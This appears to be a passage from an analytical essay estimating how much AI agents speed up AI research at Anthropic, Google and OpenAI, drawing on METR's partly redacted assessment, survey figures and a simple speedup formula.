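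Outsiders also cannot see most of the evidence that persuaded METR. According to a note at the top of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted a majority of the most informative evidence. Anthropic said it did this to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR was free to share its main conclusions and had no obvious motive to exaggerate them. But it said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another evaluator with the same access might have reached a different figure.

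Anthropic's own estimate was close to METR's. In August, it said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version of the same document, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and called a higher figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators.

METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. If Anthropic's pace has doubled, the other 20% of the gain would leave the company working at 1.2 times its old pace without AI. AI would then be multiplying the rate of progress by 2/1.2, or about 1.67.

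By contrast, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of AI research and development at Google, though it says some components are becoming automated while people remain involved. Google may get less help from its agents than Anthropic does. The findings also differ in scope, since METR's applies to progress on well-specified tasks and Google's to the whole research process. A company can write and test code much faster and still wait just as long for chips, decisions and the results of large experiments.

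### Why faster research can still depend on people

A large speedup doesn't require any agent to work alone for long. If agents took over a share *f* of the research and did it instantly, the rest would take 1 − *f* of the original time, and research would speed up by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{1-f}$$

A factor of 1.67 requires *f* to be 0.4. Agents could save that 40% in two-hour pieces, with a person choosing each piece and checking each result. Real agents take time and need supervision, so they would have to take over more than 40%, but the pieces could still be short.

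A survey in OpenAI's November study gives a similar figure. The median of 101 respondents would hypothetically give up 40% of their team's headcount to keep frontier agents for three months. If a team's output were proportional to its size, the remaining 60% would have to be 1/0.6, or 1.67, times as productive to compensate. The match with Anthropic's figure is probably a coincidence, and what people say they would trade is weak evidence of what they produce. But the survey shows that researchers can value agents very highly while still correcting them several times a day.

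The museum's engineer could work the same way. The 80-hour migration divides into about 27 three-hour parts. If the agent succeeds unassisted on 46% of them, the engineer would have to step in on about 15. The engineer might still finish in one week instead of two, but would remain the person who connects the missing records on day eight with the date format from day two and who calls the membership manager.

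The Rundown AI reports that, by Anthropic's estimate, Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February, with tasks weighted by human working time. Benjamin Todd extrapolated this growth and found that Claude would lead research there by mid-2027 and might do nearly all of it by the end of that year. Leading here means completing most of a task from a broad prompt while a person supervises, so Claude could lead a large share of the company's work by doing thousands of separate tasks that each take a few hours. Claude also supplied some of the ratings behind the 26% figure.

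The AI Futures Project's argument may not yet depend on whether agents can work alone for weeks. Its fifth premise requires only that agents speed up AI research, and METR's assessment is the best evidence so far that they do. But the faster research must then produce agents that can do other jobs, and neither METR nor OpenAI measured whether it does. The gap between 79% and 25% within OpenAI also suggests that success at one kind of work doesn't quickly spread to another, even at the company that trains the agents.

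AI agents may soon take over the most important parts of research. In interviews for the November study, OpenAI's researchers criticised agents' judgment and complained about "AI slop". They credited people with the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra that they discussed. But they said that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had helped produce key insights about pretraining for the model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. One had "no confidence" that their own advantage over agents in coming up with ideas would last.
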